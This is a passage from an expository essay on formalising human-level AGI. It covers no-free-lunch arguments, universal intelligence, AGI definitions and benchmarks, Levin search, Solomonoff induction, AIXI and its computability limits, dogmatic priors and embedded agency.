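If someone measures the starting angle to within a thousandth of a degree, the prediction may be wrong by ten degrees after four seconds. A measurement a thousand times more precise delays an error that large by only three seconds. If the end of an arm is out of place by the width of an atom, the angle is wrong by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ degrees, and this error grows to ten degrees in about eight and a half seconds.

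The pendulum is hard to predict mainly because nobody can measure its starting state precisely enough, and because draughts will disturb it anyway. The calculation is a smaller obstacle, since each extra second of prediction needs only about one more decimal digit of precision.

If someone built two double pendulums to the same design and released them from the same angle, they would be out of step within seconds, but the second would still be a double pendulum. Similarly, a good simulation goes wrong about where the arms will be at a given moment, but it can get their typical behaviour right, such as how often the lower arm swings over the top. A climate model can also produce realistic Januaries without predicting the weather on 14 January.

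AGI needs this looser kind of match. It doesn't have to say exactly what a particular person would have said, and that person might have said something else after sleeping badly. Landgrebe and Smith warn that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". For a chaotic system, that is correct about exact prediction, but it doesn't show that the approximation will be less intelligent than the original.

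A simulation can also get typical behaviour wrong. A simulated pendulum without friction never slows down, however precise the computer's arithmetic is. A model of a brain might similarly leave out something that intelligence depends on, and nobody has a complete list of those things. The noise in brains gives some reason for optimism. The same neuron responds differently to the same signal on different occasions, so anything people do reliably, such as adding 7 and 5, must work despite that noise. If a model's errors are no larger than this noise and just as random, they should do little harm.

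### Finding the program and running it

Even if the third premise is true, AGI might be possible only in the sense that no law of physics forbids it. A pig with wings large enough to lift it is possible in the same sense, but nobody knows how to breed one.

Humans all think with brains, so their existence doesn't show that anyone can find a program that does the same or afford to run it. The comparison with pigs is still a little unfair, since there are billions of humans and no flying pigs.

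*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, defines AI as the quest for the best program on a given machine. This makes AI possible by definition, because a machine with k bits of storage can hold 2ᵏ programs, and one of them must be the best or tie for best. But the best program might still be poor. Even if one of the programs is an AGI, the number of programs grows exponentially with k, so trying them all is hopeless.

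Deutsch argues that the search might be short. In his view, humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so the information that makes the difference must lie in the relatively few places where human and chimpanzee DNA differ. He infers that only a single idea may be missing. But a small change in DNA works by altering how an ape's brain develops, and programmers have no ape's brain to start from. Similarly, a few changed lines can transform a large program but be useless to someone who doesn't have the rest of it.

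Deutsch's argument allows unlimited time and memory, and the most direct way to apply it, simulating every atom in a brain, would take far too long to be practical. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Such a simulation usually advances about a femtosecond at a time, so one second of thought takes 10¹⁵ rounds of updates, or 10⁴¹ updates in total. A computer that managed 10¹⁸ updates a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years, which is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Theorists would still call the simulation efficient, because the number of updates grows only polynomially with the number of atoms and the length of time simulated. A much coarser model of the brain, or a program that works in some other way, would probably need far less computation, but we can't tell how much less from the existence of humans.

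### How far the argument gets

The first two premises establish that physics allows human-level general intelligence in a brain. If the third is also true, some computer program can have it too, so human-level AGI is possible in principle. The third premise is well supported but not proved. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible in principle has to claim that humans don't have general intelligence, that they aren't entirely physical, or that their brains do something no computer can even approximate.

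The argument falls well short of a sufficiency statement. Human performance roughly indicates the task class T and the pass mark θ, but the argument doesn't identify an algorithm A, the data D it would learn from or its chance of failure δ. It implies that some finite amount of computation C would be enough, but not how much.

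## Stating the target in a form a theorem could use

A sufficiency statement needs a task class T and a pass mark θ, and human ability defines them only roughly. To define them more precisely, some researchers score a machine over every environment a computer could simulate. Others compare its behaviour with people's, measure how quickly it learns new skills, or check it against a list of human abilities. All of these approaches have to specify which tasks count, because averaged over all conceivable tasks, no learner is better than any other.

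### Why no learner is good at everything

Suppose there are seven lamps in a row, and a learner has seen that the first four are on, off, on and off. It has to guess the other three. A learner that trusts the pattern guesses on, off, on, while a contrarian learner guesses off, on, off. The table lists every possible state of the last three lamps and how many each learner gets right.

| Lamps 5, 6 and 7 | Pattern follower | Contrarian |
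|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 2 | 1 |
| on, on, off | 1 | 2 |
| on, off, on | 3 | 0 |
| on, off, off | 2 | 1 |
| off, on, on | 1 | 2 |
| off, on, off | 0 | 3 |
| off, off, on | 2 | 1 |
| off, off, off | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both average 1.5 out of 3, the same as flipping a coin. Each lamp is on in four rows and off in four, so any guess about it is right half the time. The first four lamps don't help, because all eight rows are consistent with them. The same argument works for any number of lamps and any method of learning, including the human brain's.

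This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. The AI researcher François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any two algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems if every problem is equally likely. Real-world problems are not equally likely. If the pattern continues half the time and the other seven answers share the remaining probability equally, the pattern follower gets an average of 2.1 lamps right and the contrarian gets 0.9. A theorem about a successful learner therefore has to state which tasks count and how much weight each one gets.

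Human learning is specialised too, as Yampolskiy's examples showed. Chollet adds that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when researchers asked them to find the longest route.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula. In their model, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

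The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and it is at most 1. E contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer can calculate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

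Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. In an intelligence test, the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People who answer 10 are relying on simplicity, and the weights give higher scores to agents that do the same. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

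The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets the top score, but no computer can run it exactly. No program can compute K for every environment either, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) approximates the measure to make a practical test. A theorem could still use the measure itself, since mathematicians often prove bounds on quantities they can't compute.

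A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a "reference machine", one particular universal computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so changing the machine changes K by at most the translator's length. This hardly matters for the complexity of a very long file, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

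Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can largely determine an agent's score. In one kind of environment, the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. If such an environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, an agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is. By choosing suitable machines, Leike and Hutter could give AIXI a score near the minimum, or give a policy of doing nothing a score near the maximum.

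Those machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but nobody has found a natural way to single out one machine. A theorem could name one, which would make the target exact, but we would still need an argument that a high score on that machine amounts to general intelligence.

Setting the pass mark at human level would be hard, because nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and wonder whether people would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. A hundred bits is about 12 letters of text. Describing a hospital would surely take far more than that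 on any ordinary machine, so being a good nurse would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI as the well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Although Legg and Hutter are among its authors, the report describes human-level AGI only informally.

### Copying what people do

Another option is to require that the machine behave like a person. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. Such a rule can also describe a person. If 30 per cent of people pick 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, the machine should pick 7 about 30 per cent of the time.

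To make this exact, someone would have to write down:

- whose behaviour counts, such as one particular person's or that of a randomly chosen adult
- which situations the machine will face, how often each occurs, and how much history comes before it
- what counts as an action, such as typing, speaking or moving
- how to measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and how big a gap to allow.

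Data compression can measure the gap between programs and people at predicting text. If a program gives probability p to the next character, it can store that character in log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Legg and Hutter reported that in 2007 the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people could get down to about 1. A program that gave the right probabilities to every line of a conversation could also use them to hold a conversation.

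But small gaps add up. If the machine needs 0.01 bits per character more than the true human probabilities, the excess over 1,000 characters is 10 bits. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities would typically find a human passage of that length about 1,000 times more likely to come from a person than from the machine.

Nobody knows the human probabilities, and it would be hard to measure them directly, because almost every conversation longer than a few sentences has happened only once. A theorem can still treat them as an unknown distribution from which the data are drawn. The published proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data uses a simplified target of this kind.

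Copying people also means copying their weaknesses. To pass Turing's test, a machine may have to make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed the test because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. If the target is to allow for machines that do better than people, the theorem would need a way to score actions, and then the target is a set of tasks again.

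### Learning new skills quickly

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from ones it has already met. By this definition, if two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the first has shown more intelligence. Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice.

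For a fair comparison with humans, a machine should start with about the same knowledge as a baby. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with a basic sense of small numbers and geometry, and expect that objects don't vanish or pass through each other and that some objects pursue goals. Psychologists aren't certain that this list is right.

*Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition as the amount of time and the number of examples a system needs to learn a new task, given the same prior knowledge. It adds that the system must be able to learn while in use, not only during training. A theorem with this target would have two budgets for data and computation. D and C in the sufficiency statement cover building the system, and T would also have to limit what the finished system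 may use on each new task.

Chollet's formal definition draws on the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so an exact score would again depend on a reference machine. Unlike them, he thinks researchers should measure intelligence on the range of tasks that matter to humans, because that is the only range they can meaningfully assess. But nobody has described that range exactly.

Efficiency also may not be the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards learning from little data but ignores how much computation the agent uses.

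Even a careful test covers only part of Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions, and that on 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Counting actions leaves out what the model learned in training. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software for running the games and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, so the target would also have to specify the software used with the model.

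### Lists of abilities and jobs

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these skills into ten abilities using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

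| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

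The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these scores in August 2026, although OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.

The total depends on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could get 90 per cent and still suffer from "amnesia", because it stores no new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes giving more weight to weak areas. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

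This target is based on human abilities, but it isn't exact. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and let people do the grading, so two graders can reach different totals. For one task, remembering the gist of a story, a theorem would need to specify which stories, how long ago the system read them and how to mark its answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for being precise about whom to compare the machine with, but notes that it doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

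A list of tests can also mislead when the test-taker is a machine. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to do well on other mental tasks. But Legg and Hutter point out that a machine might be just a collection of programs written for common test questions, and useless for anything else.

Some definitions are based on work or money instead. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is fairly exact, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A better target might be the ability to do almost every job as well as people do. Anyone using that target would still need to list the jobs, which change over time, and decide who judges the work.

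*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes another scheme, in which Morris and colleagues separate how well a system does particular tasks from how many kinds of task it can do. This is close to separating θ from T, and people can disagree about both. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts GPT-6 Astra as AGI by the consultancy's own criteria, while ARC Prize does not make that claim.

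### Three hard cases

The four kinds of target differ in whether a giant lookup table, a newborn child and a system that excels at mathematics but can't learn on the job would count as generally intelligent.

| | Lookup table | Newborn | Mathematician that can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Can get close to the top score | Unknown | Probably low |
| Behaving like an adult | Passes, if it stores the right probabilities | Fails | Fails over a long enough period |
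| Learning new skills | Fails, because its skills are built in | Does well, given years | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' list | Passes, if it covers the tests | Close to 0% | At most 90% |

Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table of AIXI's actions can get as close to the top score as anyone likes, because rewards far in the future count for very little. With only two possible signals from the environment at each step, a table that covers 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰ entries. Legg and Hutter call such a machine intelligent, since they care only about how well it performs. Chollet's definition excludes it, but nobody could tell from its behaviour that it wasn't learning, because the table could include clumsy first attempts at a new game followed by steady improvement. A realistic limit on C rules out this table, as it does the table of conversations, so T doesn't have to.

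A newborn can't read or do arithmetic, so it would score close to zero on the list of abilities, even though many newborns grow into well-educated adults. It could do well on Chollet's definition if the test were long enough to include an upbringing. Both results are reasonable, because the list measures what a mind can already do and Chollet's definition measures how well it learns. A theorem about something like Turing's child machine would need to cover the machine's education, either by including the lessons in D or by testing in T how well it learns from them.

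The third case is plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Forrester observes that what the model learns during a game "dies with the run". A more limited system, which learned nothing at all while working, could get full marks for mathematics on the list but none for storing memories, so it would fail if the pass mark were 100 per cent and might pass if it were 90. If the target is human behaviour, a ten-minute conversation might not reveal that the system cannot learn, but a week of working together would. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so T has to include tasks long enough to test it.

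### Exact or human-like

Universal intelligence is exact once someone chooses the reference machine, but it gives most of its weight to environments that have little to do with human life. The list of abilities is about human life, but its scores depend on the graders. Matching human behaviour and learning skills efficiently both have an exact form, but the first leaves the human probabilities unspecified and the second leaves out the range of human tasks.

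A theorem could get around that gap without fully describing human life by stating that the algorithm works for every distribution of tasks with a certain property. Researchers could then check whether human tasks have that property. For the lamps, it would be enough that the pattern usually continues. For human tasks, the property would have to be strong enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem and still be true of everything from repairing a car to comforting a friend, and nobody has yet found such a property.

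## Algorithms proved sufficient when computation is unlimited

Theorists have written down algorithms and proved them sufficient for some very broad goals that are defined exactly, though nobody has defined human-level intelligence exactly enough for a theorem. One algorithm solves any problem whose answers a computer can check. Another learns to predict any sequence that a computer program could produce. A third gets the highest possible average reward over all the environments that a computer could simulate. They all need far too much computation to be practical, and some need an infinite amount.

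### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that can solve problems nobody knows how to solve, given only a program that checks proposed answers. The method runs every possible program in parallel, checks each output, and stops when one passes. A program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. The programs are written in a code that keeps these fractions from adding up to more than one.

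A simple variant needs only one processor. It numbers the programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). The schedule begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

Suppose the best program for the problem is A, with length ℓ(A), and it takes time T_A to produce an answer and have it checked. Since A gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ(A)) of the running time, the search finishes within

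T = 2^ℓ(A) × T_A.

The table applies this bound to solvers that take a microsecond.

| Length of the best solver | Time for Levin's search |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Useful programs are usually far longer than 100 bits.

This is a sufficiency statement because the algorithm is fully specified, needs no data and never fails if a solver exists, and the bound limits how much computation it needs. It applies to the delivery driver's question of whether there is a round trip under 100 kilometres. The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on the number of addresses, so if any program finds such trips in polynomial time whenever they exist, Levin's search does too. Computer scientists may therefore have had a polynomial-time method for finding these trips since 1973 without knowing that it runs in polynomial time.

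The method doesn't extend easily to AGI, because nobody has a program that checks for general intelligence. A human interrogator could judge Turing's test, but would have to converse with an astronomical number of broken programs. A fixed list of test questions would be quicker to mark, but the search stops at the first program that passes, and that program might only store the answers.

### A factor of five

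Hutter found a way to replace the factor 2^ℓ(A) with 5. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program that provably does the same thing. It runs three processes at once:

- The first gets 10 per cent of the time. It lists every possible proof in a fixed logical system and keeps those showing that some program meets the specification within some time limit.
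- The second also gets 10 per cent. It calculates these time limits for the input at hand and notes which program has the lowest.
- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and keeps doubling until a program finishes.

If program p provably solves the problem within t steps, the algorithm takes at most

5t + d × (time to calculate t) + c.

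The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Because each run is twice as long as the one before, the run that finishes has at most 2t steps, and all the runs together have at most 4t. The process gets 80 per cent of the time, so it finishes within 4t/0.8 = 5t.

The constants c and d depend on p but not on the input, so c hardly matters for large enough inputs. Those inputs would have to be enormous, because c is at least 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, makes c more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

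Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody has found a method that provably takes a number of steps proportional to n² log n, but if one exists, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method for very large n.

The algorithm needs a formal specification, and Hutter says that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not do the same for driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define. He proposed AIXI partly as a formal definition of this kind.

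### Predicting anything computable

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Consider again the row of lamps that begins on, off, on, off. Many programs print a sequence that starts this way. One might alternate forever, while another alternates four times and then leaves every lamp on. Solomonoff's method keeps all of them and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), as in the formula for universal intelligence. The total weight of a sequence x is

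ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is also the probability that a computer's output begins with x if its program is chosen by coin flips. To predict whether the next lamp is on or off, the method compares the weight of "on, off, on, off, on" with that of "on, off, on, off, off".

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, this method makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Whenever the method guesses wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong and drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−100), because the true program has that weight and never drops out, so it can halve at most 100 times.

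A similar result covers sequences with some randomness in them. Suppose a program of K bits computes the true probabilities, and a predictor that knows them makes E errors on average. Hutter proved that Solomonoff's method makes at most

2K ln 2 + 2√(E × K ln 2)

more. If K is 100 and E is 10,000, that is about 1,800 extra errors. If E is a million, it is about 17,000, or less than 2 per cent.

These results come close to proving that Solomonoff's method is sufficient for imitating human writing. If human text follows a probability distribution that a K-bit program can compute, the method includes that program and so gives any text at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. Compressing the text with the method's probabilities would therefore take at most K bits more than with the true ones. If K were 10⁹, Turing's guess for the imitation game, the excess over 10¹³ characters would average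 at most 0.0001 bits per character, or 0.1 bits for a 1,000-character passage. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities could then tell the machine's passages from human ones at most about 59 per cent of the time on average.

The amount of data in this example is not absurdly large, though the real K could be much larger than Turing's guess, and the training text would have to come from the same distribution as the conversations in the test. The main problem is computation, because nobody can add up the weights of infinitely many programs.

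### From prediction to action

An agent also has to choose what to do. In AIXI's model, at each step k from 1 to m, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Hutter builds the formula for choosing the agent's actions in three stages.

1. If the agent knows exactly how the environment will respond, it can work through every possible sequence of actions and pick the one with the highest total reward.
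2. If it knows only the probabilities, it works backwards from the last step. At each step it averages over the possible percepts and picks the action with the highest average, assuming that it will choose equally well later.
3. If it doesn't know the probabilities either, it uses Solomonoff's weights. Each program q is now a possible environment that takes in actions and puts out percepts.

Together these give AIXI's action at step k:

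aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The maxima are over the actions from step k to step m, and the sums are over the percepts that follow them. The last factor is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. Programs that don't reproduce the past percepts add nothing to this sum, so AIXI learns without a separate learning rule.

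AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploring. Suppose it can pull one of two levers, and only two programs still fit its observations. In both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 each time. The right lever gives nothing in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 1 in the second, which is 12 bits long. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI assigns a 20 per cent chance to the right lever giving a reward. With one pull left, AIXI chooses the left lever, because 0.3 is more than the 0.2 it expects from the right. With ten pulls left, always pulling the left lever gives a total of 3. Trying the right lever once and then using the better one gives 4.16 on average (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.7), so AIXI tries the right lever.

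### What the theorems about AIXI prove

AIXI gets the top score for universal intelligence because its formula maximises the weighted average of rewards that defines the score. A top score doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in any particular environment.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that this is true of every agent, including one that does nothing. If a rival acts differently from an agent in some situation, then some computable environment leads to that situation and afterwards gives the maximum reward forever for the agent's action and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

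No theorem can guarantee that AIXI does nearly as well in every environment as an agent that knew the environment in advance. This is impossible for any agent, because every agent risks choosing wrongly in some environment where the first action determines all future rewards.

Learning from rewards can also take exponentially longer than learning from examples. If a lock has a 100-bit code and shows only whether a guess is right, an agent can fail 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 times before opening it, whatever order it tries the codes in. A predictor of a sequence generated by a 100-bit program makes at most 100 mistakes, because it sees the right answer after each guess. Turing made a related point when he argued that a pupil needs more than rewards and punishments.

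The most encouraging theorem applies to more limited sets of environments, where a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, gets close to the best possible average reward in every environment in the set, given a long enough life. Hutter showed that a version of AIXI that considers only the environments in such a set also achieves this. The result covers many problems of choosing which lever to pull, repeated games and classification tasks, as well as simple environments where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. Human life doesn't meet that last condition, because some events, such as a death or a house fire, can't be undone.

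Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in some stronger sense but had trouble defining that sense, and he noted that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To calculate AIXI's weights exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs ever produce the percepts that the agent has seen. Some programs run forever without producing them, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always identify programs that never stop. A computer can run the programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one that produces those percepts. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

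*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a computer cannot even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the action of AIXI as first defined for an endless future. One reason is that two actions can be exactly equally good, and establishing that they are tied is hard, so the guesses may switch between them forever. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the interaction never ends. The paper solves both problems by changing the definition and accepting an action whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best. A computer's guesses eventually settle on such an action, but there is no general way to know when they have.

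### AIXItl, the version with limits

Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already proposed a computable alternative, which is to run all programs up to a certain length for a certain time and use the best output. The difficulty is telling which output is best. In the finished version, AIXItl, each program outputs an action together with an estimate of the future reward it will earn. The algorithm then works as follows:

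1. It checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward under Solomonoff's weights.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs, and cuts off any that takes longer than t.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets these limits. Each step takes on the order of t × 2^l time. If l were Turing's 10⁹ bits, 2^l would have about 300 million digits. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

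Hutter concludes that if a computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXItl "is such a solution". This is nearly right, but AIXItl has a guarantee only against programs whose estimates can be justified with a proof. People often act well without being able to prove anything about the results. A program that worked the same way might have to output an estimate of zero, and AIXItl could then choose a worse program with a higher provable estimate.

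### Priors that stop AIXI exploring

The choice of reference machine affects an agent's score. It can also stop AIXI from exploring, as Leike and Hutter proved using what they call a dogmatic prior.

Take any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. Now imagine an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν pays nothing from then on. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose weights are

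ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ predict exactly the same percepts, so no experience can shift the balance between them. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so AIXI expects less than 0.01 from departing from the policy. It will therefore keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and will never find out whether the right lever pays 1.

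In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct binary digit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because it is shown the correct digit whatever it predicts, whereas AIXI's observations depend on its own actions. Changing the universal machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions.

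Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary computer would not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but "always pull the left lever" takes very few bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to sets of environments that don't include the mixture ξ, so excluding ξ doesn't avoid the problem either.

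Leike and Hutter's alternative is BayesExp, an agent that adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. On any machine, the average gap between its expected reward and the best reward still available to it shrinks to zero. This guarantee is weak because the comparison is only with reward still available, so an agent trapped in a pit meets it easily. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

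### An agent outside its world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. A real machine is part of the world, and a power cut or a hammer can change how it chooses its actions. AIXI has no hypothesis in which this happens. Its hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI isn't, so it can't represent itself or another AIXI exactly.

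The simplest fix is to predict actions and percepts together, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied this idea in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never reliably learns this rule. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it does learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. An adversary might choose the bad sequences, but nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself.

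A more successful approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even if those programs also consult the device. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. An AIXI-like agent that uses the oracle can belong to the set of environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle in the limit. However, the agent's computation is still unbounded.

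Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to build a fuller theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents form hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves, so they predict their own actions too. Because the true universe is among these hypotheses, their predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when several such agents are predicting one another. They can also reason that similar agents tend to act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent playing this game against an exact copy of itself will cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

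This removes the main logical objection to AIXI as a model of a machine in the world. It does nothing to reduce the cost.

### What past data can save

Levin's search is so slow partly because it begins each problem with no knowledge. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, worked out how much past data can help when a program can check the answers. They proved that the largest possible speed-up is

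speed-up = 2^I(h : D),

where h is the solution, D is the data and I(h : D) is the information they share. This is the number of bits that the data saves in the shortest description of the solution. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 40 with the help of the data, they share 60 bits. For the microsecond solver, that cuts the search from 4 × 10¹⁶ years to 13 days.

The same idea works for any method of guessing programs. If the method generates the right program with probability m, a universal search based on it takes about 1/m times as long as that program, not counting the overhead of simulating it. Coin flips generate a given 100-bit program with probability 2^(−100). A trained language model might generate it with probability one in a million, so if the program runs in a microsecond, the search would take about a second. The search has to divide its time among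 many attempts, because some programs run for so long that finishing each guess before starting the next can make the expected search time infinite.

Achille and Soatto also proved that the exponent can't exceed the complexity of the process that produced the data. No amount of data from a 20-bit process can speed up a search by more than a factor of about a million. A universal search could have found that process on its own in about a million tries. Large speedups therefore require data from a complex process, and human writing probably comes from one.

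These theorems limit how much a perfect learner could save. They don't show that any practical training method gets close to that limit, and nobody can compute I(h : D) in general. Achille and Soatto warn that a system with enough computation can solve everything by brute force without learning anything, so they would measure intelligence by success per unit of time.

### From AIXI to trained networks

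In a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues argue that the theory of AIXI gives some support to the way companies now build AI. Their argument has three steps.

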